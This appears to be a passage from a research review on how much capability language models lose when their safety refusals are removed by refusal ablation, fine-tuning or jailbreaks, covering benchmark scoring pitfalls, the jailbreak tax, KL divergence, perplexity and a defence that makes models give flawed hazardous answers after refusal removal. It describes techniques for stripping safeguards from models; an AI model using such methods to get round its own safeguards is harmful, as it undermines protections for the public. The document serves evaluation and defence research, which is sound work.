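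The automated GSM8K score fell from 79.7% to 57.3%, a loss of 22.4 points. The team read the replies and found that none of the 1,319 marked the final number with a row of hash signs, the format that standard scorers search for. The scoring program had fallen back on a cruder rule and often picked up a number from the middle of the working. With a corrected rule, 917 answers were correct, or 69.5%. The scoring error accounted for more than half of the apparent loss, leaving a loss of 10.2 points.

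The corrected loss of 10.2 points is also uncertain. The team checked 20 of the answers that the new rule accepted and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. They also report 79.7% for the original model under both rules, which suggests that they rescored only the modified model. If the old rule also missed some of the original model's correct answers, the true loss would be larger than 10.2 points. Evaluators who change the extraction rule should apply it to both models.

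Young also scored GSM8K by strict matching, so part of Yi's 18.81-point fall may come from correct numbers in the wrong format. Young archived the raw outputs, so someone could settle the question by scoring them again.

A change in how readily the model gives one particular answer can have a similar effect. Chacón Menke and Tan gave their models a test of everyday morality, which describes an action and asks whether it is wrong. After refusal ablation, Qwen2.5's score fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they read examples, they found that the modified model almost always answered "no". A model that always answers "no" judges every acceptable action correctly and every wrongful one incorrectly, regardless of what it understands about them.

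The same model did much better on multiple-choice questions. Its score on the ethics questions in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, fell by 8.0 points, from 85.4% to 77.4%, and its score on questions about offensive content did not fall. Qwen2.5 may have lost some moral judgement, but the 20-point drop mostly reflects a new bias against labelling actions wrong. Evaluators can distinguish the two by reporting accuracy separately for wrongful and acceptable actions. If accuracy falls sharply on one and rises on the other, the model has become biased towards one answer.

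Reasoning models can also fail to finish their answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited the length of replies, and some edited models repeated themselves or wrote gibberish until they reached the limit. With one version of the edit, the share of unfinished replies from gpt-oss-20b rose from 2.4% to 39.9%. Those replies were to prompts the original model refuses, and the benchmark scores come from another version of the edit, with which only 4.1% went unfinished. An unfinished reply is a fault because the user gets no answer, but it is a different fault from bad reasoning. If a scorer marks both as wrong, an evaluator cannot tell which of them the edit caused unless unfinished replies are also counted separately.

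### What explains the spread

These experiments suggest three reasons why some modified models lose so much more capability than others: the length of the task, the model's family, and the way the edit was made.

Several of the results are consistent with larger losses on longer tasks. The most damaged Yi lost twelve times as many points on GSM8K as on MMLU, and the reasoning models mostly did worse on problems that need long working. Two models appear in more than one experiment. Qwen3-8B gained 0.7 points on MMLU in one, and the Llama-based reasoning model's MMLU score did not change in another. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both on three reasoning benchmarks. Scores fell in all but two of their twelve comparisons, so each model must have lost points on at least one benchmark. However, different teams edited the models, so the tests were not the only difference between the experiments.

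Small errors that accumulate over many steps can't account for all of Yi's loss. If every GSM8K problem took eight steps, the most in the set, and one wrong step spoiled the answer, Yi would have got 95.8% of steps right originally and 92.2% at its lowest modified score. That loss of 3.6 points per step is more than twice the loss on MMLU, and the gap would be wider with fewer steps per problem. Either the edit harmed arithmetic more than it harmed knowledge, or part of the loss comes from the format of the answers. Models can also lose accuracy on short questions. Qwen2.5 lost about as much on the shortened TruthfulQA as on the shortened GSM8K, and Gemma 2 lost 6.0 points on the shortened TruthfulQA while gaining on the shortened GSM8K.

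Llama-3.1-8B held its MMLU score in two separate experiments, while Qwen2.5 and some earlier Qwen models scored lower than before. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both gained slightly after refusal ablation. Generations of a model family are trained differently, so a result for one is weak evidence about the next.

The most direct evidence is for the effect of the edit itself. Young's three versions of Yi started from the same weights, yet their GSM8K scores differed by as much as 20.3 points, which neither the task nor the model family can explain. The edit may not matter most everywhere, though, because the three versions of Mistral all scored within a point of the original. The damage seems to depend on the combination of edit and model, and in Yi it showed up on GSM8K but mostly not on MMLU.

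No experiment here varied all three factors together. An experiment that did would apply several edits to each of several models, match the edits by how many refusals remained, repeat each edit, include random edits, and use both short and long tasks. For now, a figure such as "a loss of 2 points" describes one modified model on one test and is a poor guide to how much capability models generally lose when refusals are removed.

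### Refusals installed on harmless questions

All these benchmarks consist of questions that the original model answers, so they cannot show whether its answers on refused subjects get worse. To address this, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took questions that a model normally answers, such as school mathematics, and made the model refuse them. They then undid the refusal and compared the results with those of the untouched model. Because the questions have known answers and the untouched model never refused them, any drop in accuracy can be measured.

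The team used 1,000 GSM8K problems, 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP and some harder mathematics problems. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse, either by instructing them to decline the subject or by fine-tuning them to do so. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the GSM8K problems when instructed and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

They measure the damage with a figure they call the jailbreak tax:

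tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered items) / baseline accuracy

The untouched 70-billion-parameter model got 93.9% of the GSM8K problems right. Suppose that, after someone undoes the refusal, it answers 600 of the 1,000 problems and gets 480 of those right. Its accuracy on the answered problems is 80%, and the tax is (93.9 − 80) / 93.9, or about 15%. The calculation excludes the 400 problems the model still refuses, so the tax does not measure how often the model answers.

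The formula depends on what counts as an answered item. In one passage, the paper counts an attempt as successful only if the answer is correct and in the required format. If only successful attempts counted as answered, accuracy among answered items would always be 100%, so the formula makes sense only if wrong answers count too. The formula can also compare accuracy on different questions, because the baseline covers all the items and the second figure covers only those the model answered. If the model still refuses the hard ones, the tax will look too low. An evaluator can avoid this by recalculating the baseline on the answered items alone.

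Training a model to refuse a subject might itself damage the model, in which case the capability loss would not come from removing the refusal. To check this, the team tested versions of the smallest model on subjects they had not been trained to refuse. On 1,425 MMLU questions in the humanities and social sciences, the untouched model scored 83.6% and the version fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6%. On the easiest level of a mathematics test, the untouched model scored 88.5% and a version fine-tuned to refuse biology scored 87.0%. The team judged neither difference significant.

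An installed refusal may still behave differently from one produced by a developer's own safety training. To test the latter, the team had a language model reword GSM8K problems to mention criminal or dangerous subjects while keeping the same numbers and answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, refused 92.8% of them. Because an odd scenario could make a problem harder even for a model willing to solve it, the team also wrote a control version of each problem, replacing the dangerous subject with something harmless but equally out of place in mathematics, such as unicorns or magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model solved the harmless version.

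The control mattered because the largest Llama model scored 95.1% on GSM8K but only 52.0% on the unicorn problems. The two sets may differ in more than their wording, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of rewording. Still, an evaluator who compared scores on the dangerous versions with the ordinary GSM8K score could have blamed undoing the refusal for a difference of up to 43 points that was already there.

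However, keeping only solved problems could account for part of any measured drop. If a model's answers vary between attempts, it will have solved some of those problems by luck and will miss a few of them the next time. Running the model several times on each harmless version before choosing which problems to keep would reduce this effect.

One pair of problems illustrates a capability loss. In the harmless version, the model correctly calculated that one worker earned 20 kilograms of cargo more than another after 20 shipments. It refused to solve the version involving illegal cargo. After the team bypassed the refusal, the model wrote a detailed solution but wrongly divided the shipments among different pay rates and arrived at 7. A judge without the correct answer could easily have mistaken this for a competent reply.

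The tax ranged from close to zero to about 92% (91% in the results section, 92% in the abstract). At 91%, the 70-billion-parameter model would get about 8% of its answered GSM8K problems right, compared with 93.9% before. With the reworded problems and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the accuracy drop reached 26%. Methods that got past refusals equally often had very different taxes, so a high compliance rate is weak evidence of good answers. Larger models did no better. The tax did not rise steadily as the mathematics became harder, and two methods had their highest tax on GSM8K, the easiest of the mathematics tests.

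Most of these results do not measure collateral capability loss, because nearly all of the methods change the prompt and not the weights. The model keeps its original ability, but the altered prompt makes that ability harder to use. When a method adds distracting text to a problem or changes how it is written, even a model that had never learned to refuse might answer incorrectly.

One arm did change the weights, by fine-tuning the two smaller Llama models to answer the refused subject again. The models largely kept their accuracy on both GSM8K and the biosecurity questions, so undoing a refusal by further training need not damage the answers. But the fine-tuning also trained the models to answer accurately in the subject being tested, so an improvement in skill could have hidden some damage. A narrow, recently installed refusal may also be easier to undo than a developer's safety training,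 which covers many subjects.

None of the arms used refusal ablation or any other direct edit of the weights, but the design would suit such a test well. An evaluator could install a refusal to do mathematics, remove it with the edit, and compare the model with its untouched version. A random edit of the same kind would show how much of any loss was specific to the refusal signal.

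## Experiments that test the same models with exact and open-ended questions

To find out whether an exact-answer benchmark misses damage, an evaluator has to give both the original and the modified model that benchmark and an open-ended test. If the modified model keeps the original's benchmark score but writes worse answers on the open-ended test, the benchmark missed damage. Few studies have tested models both ways, and each has a weakness that limits what it can prove.

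Ideally, the models would answer the same questions in both formats. If the multiple-choice test is about biology and the open-ended test is about films, a drop in only the open-ended score could simply mean that the model lost knowledge about films. The judge also has to check whether the open-ended answers are correct, because otherwise it may mark down curt answers and reward confident ones regardless of accuracy.

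Even then, the difference between two drops may be due to chance. Suppose the multiple-choice score falls by 1 point with a standard error of 1, and the open-ended score falls by 6 points with a standard error of 4. If the two errors are independent, the 5-point difference between the drops has a standard error of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 points, so chance could easily explain it.

### Trivia answers after fine-tuning

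Dombrowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They took eleven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and made three fine-tuned versions of each. They also applied refusal ablation to nine of the models. Some of the fine-tuned versions still refused many hazardous requests, so not all of the fine-tuning counts as removing safety training.

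Each version took WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and answered 100 trivia questions in its own words. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of the trivia answers. The original models should not refuse harmless trivia, so their ratings give a usable baseline. The table shows the range of changes across the three fine-tuned versions of five of the models.

| Model | Original trivia rating | Change in trivia rating (pp) | Change on WMDP biology (pp) | Change on WMDP cybersecurity (pp) |
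|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | −22 to −7 | 0 | −1 to +1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | −23 to −10 | 0 to +1 | −2 to −1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97% | −8 to −5 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | −19 to −16 | −1 to 0 | 0 to +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | −13 to −8 | −4 to 0 | −9 to −1 |

All 33 fine-tuned versions got lower trivia ratings than their originals, by 12 points on average. Their WMDP accuracy fell by an average of only 0.5 points in biology, 0.7 in chemistry and 1.4 in cybersecurity. The paper's text gives the fall in quality as 10 to 30 points, but its tables show falls of 5 to 23. The nine versions with refusal ablation had ratings from 5 points below to 1 point above their originals.

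The multiple-choice questions did detect some of the damage. One version of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 63% to 54% on the cybersecurity questions, and its trivia rating fell from 97% to 84%. But WMDP scores were a poor guide to which models were most damaged. The version of Llama-3.1-8B with the largest fall in trivia quality, 23 points, barely changed on WMDP. Its biology score stayed the same, its chemistry score rose 2 points and its cybersecurity score fell 2.

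With 100 questions, a small fall in one rating could be due to chance. The smallest fall was from 97% to 92%, in a version of the largest Llama model, and the standard error of that difference could be as high as 3.2 points. A fall of 23 points is well beyond chance variation, and chance would not lower all 33 ratings.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the loss of quality shrinks as models get larger. The largest Llama model lost less than most of the smaller ones, but the Qwen models show no steady trend. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 5 to 16 points, and the 72-billion-parameter model lost 8 to 13. The trivia may also have been too easy for the largest models, whose original ratings were 97%. A model might lose some of its ability to answer much harder questions and still do well on this test.

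We can't tell from the ratings what kind of damage the fine-tuning did. For example, one question is who wrote the play on which Mussorgsky based his opera *Boris Godunov*, and the answer is Alexander Pushkin. If the original model replies with a full sentence about Pushkin and the fine-tuned model gives only his surname, a judge of quality may prefer the first reply, though both are correct. If the fine-tuned model instead names Tolstoy, it has made a factual error. The trivia set includes answers, so the team could have counted factual errors separately by matching the models' replies against them, but they report only the quality rating.

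The two tests also cover different subjects. A model that lost some knowledge of films and opera but kept its knowledge of biology would get much the same scores as one that kept all its knowledge but became worse at writing answers. The results are good evidence that WMDP alone can miss a decline that users would notice, but weaker evidence that the multiple-choice format is the reason.

### An estimate of danger that leaves out answer quality

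Dombrowski and colleagues use the multiple-choice scores to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way to measure this would be to ask realistic hazardous questions and compare the replies with answers from experts. The team knows of no such test and warns that publishing one could be a security risk. Instead, they multiply two figures that they can measure:

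estimated capability = compliance rate × multiple-choice accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of open-ended hazardous requests that the model answers, as judged by an LLM, and accuracy is the model's score on WMDP. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of the biology requests and scored 73% on WMDP biology, so its estimate is the product of the two, 0.53. The original model answered almost none of the requests, so its estimate is close to zero. The team calls the difference between the two models' estimates the safety gap.

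Neither factor measures whether the model's written answers are correct. The compliance judge reads them only to decide whether the model complied, and the accuracy comes from separate multiple-choice questions. The trivia rating of this same version of Llama fell by 23 points, but the estimate would be 0.53 even if it had not.

The estimate would also be about 0.25 for a model that knew nothing but complied with every request and guessed on every WMDP question. Multiplying the factors is valid only if a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and complies with 70 of the requests. The formula gives 49 correct answers, but the true number could be from 40 to 70, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

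The team acknowledges that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. Leaving out the damage is a clear fault when judging one damaged copy of a model. But a risk assessor may want to know what the original could do if someone removed its refusals without damaging it. A test that is insensitive to the damage may come closer to that, though it would still measure only the ability to choose an answer.

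Leaving out answer quality could also affect comparisons between models. Dombrowski and colleagues find that the safety gap widens as models get larger. In the Llama family, fine-tuning worsened the trivia answers of the smaller models more than those of the largest. If it had the same effect on answers about hazardous subjects, an estimate that included their quality would rise even faster with model size.

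### The same questions in forced choice and free text

An experiment from 2026 tested whether the small drops in TruthfulQA scores after refusal ablation would be larger if the models wrote their own answers. The experimenters applied refusal ablation to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, then gave the original and modified versions the same 790 TruthfulQA questions in exact and open-ended formats. Using the same questions avoids the change of subject that complicates the trivia results.

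In the forced-choice test, a program compared the probabilities that the model assigned to one true answer and one false answer. Qwen gave the true answer the higher probability on 49.9% of the questions before the edit and 46.3% after it. In the free-answer test, the model wrote a reply, and an LLM judge checked it against lists of true and false answers. The judge was not told which version of the model had written the reply. A reply counted as false if the judge found any false claim in it and a second, stronger judge agreed.

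The original Qwen made a false claim in 18.6% of its replies and the modified version in 30.6%. Replies changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on 20. McNemar's statistic for that split is 66.9, far above the threshold for significance. Llama's share of false replies rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, while Gemma's fell slightly, from 31.5% to 30.8%.

The experimenters preregistered the free-answer test, writing down their predictions, judging rules and analysis before any model answered. They predicted that Gemma would not change, because its forced-choice score had not clearly fallen. Both formats showed changes in the same models, so the forced-choice test did detect the effect, but it gave a much smaller figure for Qwen than the free-answer test did.

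A fall of 3.6 points and a rise of 12 points are not directly comparable. In forced choice, the original Qwen picked the false answer half the time, yet it made false claims in fewer than a fifth of its open-ended replies. A model writing freely can give an answer other than the two stored ones. A longer reply also contains more claims, any one of which can make it count as false.

One question was who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The original Qwen answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the modified version confidently named the wrong person. Much of the rise came from invented details like this one, often added to answers that were otherwise correct. If the modified model also wrote longer answers, some of the rise could come from their length. Evaluators could check this by comparing the proportion of each model's claims that are false.

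The experimenters argue that Qwen still had the relevant knowledge. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal signals, and it was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% after. A standard check based on KL divergence also showed little change on ordinary prompts. If they are right, the edit changed what the model asserts without removing facts from it. Users still get less correct answers, so the edit changed more than the model's tone.

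These results need independent confirmation. The experimenters posted them to an online forum, but its automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited with a language model. The rule doesn't concern the data, but there is no assurance that anyone else has checked them. The experimenters also edited each model only once. Chacón Menke and Tan found that a Gemma 2 model's score fell 6 points on a shortened TruthfulQA, so the lack of any effect on Gemma in these experiments may depend on the edit or on the version of the test.

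### Rewritten answers

Some studies count how many free-form answers change after an edit, without judging whether they are better or worse. Dang and Ngo (2026) report in *Centered Ablation* that one edit intended to stop a Llama model from refusing also changed 44% of its answers to harmless prompts.

A modified model can rewrite an answer without making it worse. Under greedy decoding, a small shift in probabilities can change one early word, and every later word depends on it. For example, the original model might suggest cold water first for a wine stain and the modified model might suggest salt, yet both might give good advice. The rewrite rate is therefore similar to the flip rate on a benchmark, except that two versions of a free-form answer can be equally good.

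To learn whether the changes amount to a loss, a judge has to compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Suppose 44 of 100 answers change, and the judge must choose the better answer in each changed pair. If the judge prefers each model's answer 22 times, there is no evidence of a loss. If the judge prefers the original's answer 33 times and the modified model's 11 times, McNemar's statistic is 11, and the modified model is almost certainly worse by that judge's standards. The rewrite rate is 44% in both cases, so it can't show whether there was a loss.

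A rewrite rate still helps a reviewer decide what to read. If only 2% of the answers have changed, the reviewer can read every changed answer. If the rate is high, a benchmark score alone is weak evidence about the model's writing, and the evaluator needs a proper comparison. Some rewritten answers may also have broken down into repetition, which is clearly damage, although Dang and Ngo found that two automated safety judges scored such text in opposite directions.

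### Higher scores from a model that answers in single letters

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task, with no attempt to remove refusals, can raise its test score but ruin its written answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, then tested each model on its task and on 1,840 unsafe prompts from existing safety benchmarks.

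One task was ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions in school science. Training on it raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.2% to 86.9%. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, flagged 27.0% of the original model's replies to the unsafe prompts and 48.7% of the fine-tuned model's. An evaluator with only these figures would conclude that the model had become both more capable and more dangerous.

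The team read the replies from a copy of this model trained on ARC and found that most were incoherent single characters. ARC answers are single letters, and the model had started answering other questions the same way. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives the user no help. A Llama model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence, and Llama Guard labeled that unsafe too.

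The length of the training answers seems to matter. The answers averaged one token in ARC and about four in the true-or-false task, the two tasks where the team found this problem. In GSM8K they averaged 288 tokens, because each answer includes the working. After training on GSM8K, the same Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.7% to 72.8%, and the share of its replies that Llama Guard flagged fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

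These results do not show that the models lost the ability to write. The team did not test them on harmless open-ended questions, and a model that answers "C" out of habit might write a good paragraph if the prompt asked for full sentences. An evaluator could test this by repeating the questions with that instruction and a worked example. The fine-tuning changed the model's default format if the answers recover, and did deeper damage if they do not.

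The same problem could affect a study of refusal removal. An evaluator who counts every reply without a refusal as compliance would rate a model as fully compliant even if it answered each hazardous question with a single letter such as "B". If the model also scored well on multiple-choice questions, the evaluator would rate its dangerous capability as high even though it had written no usable answers. Reading even a small sample of the replies would reveal the mistake.

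### Models trained to give flawed answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence for open-weight models. It trains a model to behave normally while its refusals are intact, but to give fluent answers containing a serious error once someone removes the refusals. This is meant to make the modified model useless to an attacker who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

Russinovich tested eight models from five families on hazardous requests in chemistry and biology that he had left out of the training. An LLM judge identified three to seven critical elements in each answer and based its verdict on the weakest one. It called an answer fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. After Russinovich removed the refusals, seven of the defended models gave fatally flawed answers 51–90% of the time. The eighth did so 20% of the time and did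 not meet the standard he had set for the defence.

He also removed the refusals from undefended copies of the same models, which shows how many of the errors came from the defence:

| Model | Fatally flawed answers, defended | Fatally flawed answers, undefended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51% | 13% |

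This scoring is strict because one wrong element fails the whole answer. If an answer depends on five elements and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, 41% of its answers will contain at least one error. A model can therefore have a high rate of fatal flaws even when most of what it writes is correct.

The defence barely affected the exact-answer scores. MMLU scores matched the originals within the margin of error, GSM8K scores fell by no more than 2 points, and WMDP scores did not fall by more than chance would explain. However, Russinovich reports these scores for the defended models with their refusals intact, while the flawed answers came from the same models after he removed the refusals. The comparison therefore shows that benchmarks run before the removal do not predict how the model will behave afterwards. He would need to run the same benchmarks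 on the models without refusals to show that multiple-choice accuracy does not drop when the written answers fail.

After removing the refusals, he ran one test with an answer key. The questions were about specific details of harmless laboratory protocols, and he withheld the answer options so that the models had to supply the details themselves. Across seven models, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by only 2.9 percentage points on average, though gpt-oss-20b lost 9.8. The models had to write their answers in this test too, so the format cannot explain why the loss was so much smaller than on hazardous requests. The defence targets hazardous subjects, so a test on harmless ones would miss most of its effect whether the questions were multiple-choice or open-ended.

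Even an open-ended test on the right subject can miss these errors if the scorer does not check whether answers are correct. One of the tests that Russinovich used awards marks for including expected content. When he tried it on 24 high-scoring answers with falsified details, none lost marks. In another test, an LLM judge scored the apparent quality of Qwen3-14B's answers at 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% of those from the defended model had fatal flaws, compared with 38% of those from the undefended model.

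Those verdicts also came from a language model, although a blinded expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the expert could assess. The difference between the two copies is large enough to remain even if a moderate number of verdicts were wrong.

Russinovich trained these models to fail in this way, so the results show what can happen when someone removes refusals, not what usually happens. The undefended copies are closer to the ordinary case. Their rate of fatal flaws ranged from 2% to 45%, but there is no earlier rate for comparison because the original models refuse the same requests. The 45% for gpt-oss-20b could reflect damage from the modification or gaps in the original model's knowledge. An evaluator could separate the two by making a model refuse harmless questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and then removing those refusals.

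### Changes that are not losses

A model can also behave differently after refusal ablation without becoming less capable. In another preregistered experiment from 2026, the original and modified versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B predicted whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week. They made 21,600 predictions covering 18 weeks. None of the models refused, so refusals could not explain any difference between the versions.

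Both modified models were more optimistic than their originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also wrote longer justifications for their predictions and used fewer words of doubt when the experimenters made them criticize their own reasoning. Stated confidence fell for Gemma and rose for Qwen. The experimenters measured how well each version followed instructions and ruled out a decline in that ability as the cause of the optimism.

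They also found two errors in their set-up. In a pilot, they had compared versions compressed by different methods, and an outdated chat template had garbled the prompt without producing a warning. Either error could have caused a difference between the models unrelated to removing refusals. The final comparison used the uncompressed official models, with the same software and prompt for every version.

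Neither the original nor the modified models showed any forecasting skill, so the modified models had not become worse forecasters. Scoring them against an answer key could still have made them look better or worse. Suppose both models are guessing, but the original predicts a rise half the time and the modified model does so 62% of the time. If 55% of the shares rise, the original will be right 50% of the time and the modified model 51.2%. If only 45% rise, the modified model's accuracy will be 48.8%. As with the test of everyday morality, scoring the two kinds of outcome separately shows the bias, because the modified model scores 12 points higher than the original on the shares that rose and 12 points lower on those that fell.

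## Measures that need no correct answer: output shift and fluency

Evaluators can compare the original and modified models without the answer key that an exact-answer benchmark needs or the judge that an open-ended test needs. They measure how far the modified model's output probabilities have moved from the original's, or how natural its text looks. Researchers often report these measurements as evidence that a modification did little harm to the model.

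### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If P holds the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q holds the modified model's, the formula is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum covers every token i that the model could write next. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

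Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a true answer and 0.45 to a false one, and the modification swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55), or about 0.02 nats. This is tiny, but under greedy decoding the model now gives the false answer every time.

A larger divergence can leave the answer unchanged. If the probabilities of four options go from 0.60, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 to 0.40, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.08 nats, four times as much, and the model still picks the first option.

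The figure also depends on which model comes first in the formula. In his 2025 comparison, Young puts the original first, while *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) puts the modified model first. If a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.90 and the only alternative rises from 0.01 to 0.10, Young's order gives 0.07 nats and the reverse gives 0.14. With a cut-off of 0.1 nats, the model would pass under Young's order but fail under the reverse.

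### What the usual figure leaves out

Evaluators of modified models usually compute the divergence on only the first token of each answer. Young averaged it over 100 harmless prompts and treated a value below 0.1 as excellent preservation and one above 1.0 as a sign of a significant shift.

Divergence measured only at the first token of an answer is a poor guide to the sixth step of a calculation, because the first token is often a word such as "The" or "To". Small shifts also add up over a long answer. If the tokens of a 200-token answer contribute an average of 0.02 nats each, the divergence between the models' whole answers is 4 nats.

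An average over prompts can hide a large change on one of them. Suppose the original model gives the first token of one answer a probability close to 1, and the modified model gives that token only 5%. The divergence on that prompt is about ln(1/0.05), or 3 nats. If the other 99 prompts are unaffected, the average is only 0.03 nats, which suggests that the model has barely changed.

Evaluators measure divergence on harmless prompts. The modification is meant to change how the model responds to requests that the original refuses, so a large divergence on those requests can't be used as a sign of damage. The result therefore doesn't measure damage on subjects the original declines to discuss.

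Harmless prompts may not cover the behaviour that changed. In the TruthfulQA experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the divergence was 0.034 on ordinary prompts, although the share of replies containing a false claim rose by 12 points. The experimenters did not measure divergence on the TruthfulQA questions, but they argue that it would also be low there because the model was almost evenly split between true and false answers, so a small change could reverse its choice.

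Their inference is weaker than it looks because the even split they cite does not show that Qwen was undecided on each question. Qwen preferred the true answer on 49.9% of the questions, which could happen even if it was nearly certain every time. Computing the divergence on the TruthfulQA questions would settle the matter, as the experimenters acknowledge.

KL divergence increases whether a model's answers get better, get worse or are merely worded differently. Young's 2025 results show how poorly it can track capability loss. The table gives one modified version of each model.

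| Model | First-token KL divergence | Change on GSM8K (pp) | Change on MMLU (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | −4.47 | −0.49 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | −18.81 | −1.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | −0.15 | −0.28 |

Mistral diverged most from its original and lost the least on both benchmarks. DeepSeek was the only model with a divergence under 0.1, but it lost more than 4 points on GSM8K. A lower divergence therefore does not guarantee a smaller loss, though three models with one run each are too few to estimate how closely the two are related in general.

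### When the modification was chosen for its low divergence

Some people modify a model by having a program try many versions and keep one with few refusals and a low KL divergence. Because they chose the version partly for its low KL divergence, that figure is weak evidence that the modification did no harm.

One reason is luck. Suppose 100 versions all have a true divergence of 0.12, and measuring it on a small set of prompts adds an independent random error of about 0.02 to each. The lowest of the 100 measurements will typically be near 0.07. That version appears to meet a limit of 0.1, but its measured divergence on fresh prompts would probably be about 0.12. In practice, the versions are measured on the same prompts, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller.

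A second problem would remain even if the measurement were perfect. The search favors versions of the model that change the first token of harmless answers least, and it does not penalize damage anywhere else. The lower the search drives the measured shift, the less an evaluator can infer from it about the model's arithmetic or long explanations.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested whether limiting first-token divergence also limits capability loss. He selected every modified model under a divergence limit of 0.1, then ran five benchmarks covering knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming. Two models that he made as controls lost an average of 21.4 and 8.1 percentage points. He concludes that first-token divergence "did not bound capability loss". The limit was also inexact, since one model chosen under it measured 0.107 when he scored the finished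 copy.

Fresh prompts and whole answers can give an evaluator better evidence. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless prompts that the search had not used, calculated how much lower each token's log probability was under the modified model, and averaged the results. A value of 0.05 means that the modified model typically gives each token about 95% of its original probability.

This measure does not show whether a shift is harmful. Four modified models published by others scored between 0.085 and 0.151, while the best versions from Young's own searches scored between 0.042 and 0.060. Yet the average benchmark scores of those four published models stayed within a point of the originals'. Part of the shift may have been intended. Of the 350 prompts, 250 come from a set of safe requests designed to reveal excessive refusal, and if the original model declined some of them, the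 modified model should assign those refusals a lower probability.

The modified model also writes no text of its own in this test; it only assigns probabilities to the original model's text. The test would therefore not show if the modified model, when writing for itself, would make a mistake in the second sentence and repeat itself from then on.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference model. The reference model reads the text and assigns each token a probability, given the tokens before it:

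perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens. If the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text, the perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if each token had been one of about 2.8 equally likely options. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Evaluators use perplexity in two ways. They can measure a reference model's perplexity on the modified model's output, which tests whether that output is fluent. They can also measure the modified model's perplexity on a fixed text, which tests how well it still predicts ordinary language.

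Neither measure tests whether an answer is correct. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a system that should reproduce a sentence about the weather but produces "A dog is sleeping on the sofa". This output can have a low perplexity because it is good English. A garbled version of the weather sentence would score much worse, even if a reader could still work out its meaning.

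A single wrong word has little effect on the perplexity of a long answer. Suppose a 200-token answer has a perplexity of 3.30, and the modified model replaces a correct name that had a probability of 0.30 with a wrong one that has a probability of 0.01. If nothing else changes, the perplexity rises only to 3.36. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a related formal result for idealized models that copy strings of zeros and ones. As such a model becomes more confident on some inputs, it can get others wrong with no visible effect on perplexity.

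Bad writing can also have low perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities of several short passages. A repetitive passage and one in very simple language had some of the lowest scores, while a well-formed passage that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. Unfamiliar words raise the score most in short texts, where the reference model has little context. A modified model that started writing longer, plainer answers could therefore appear more fluent than the original without having improved.

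The opposite error is to read a rise in perplexity as a loss of ability when only the formatting has got worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of edits meant to reduce demographic bias, uses perplexity to detect stray dashes and irregular spacing in lists of labels. Two kinds of edit raised perplexity by 29% and 30%, but 93.6% and 92.5% of their outputs were still valid, about the same as the 92.4% for a third kind that left perplexity almost unchanged.

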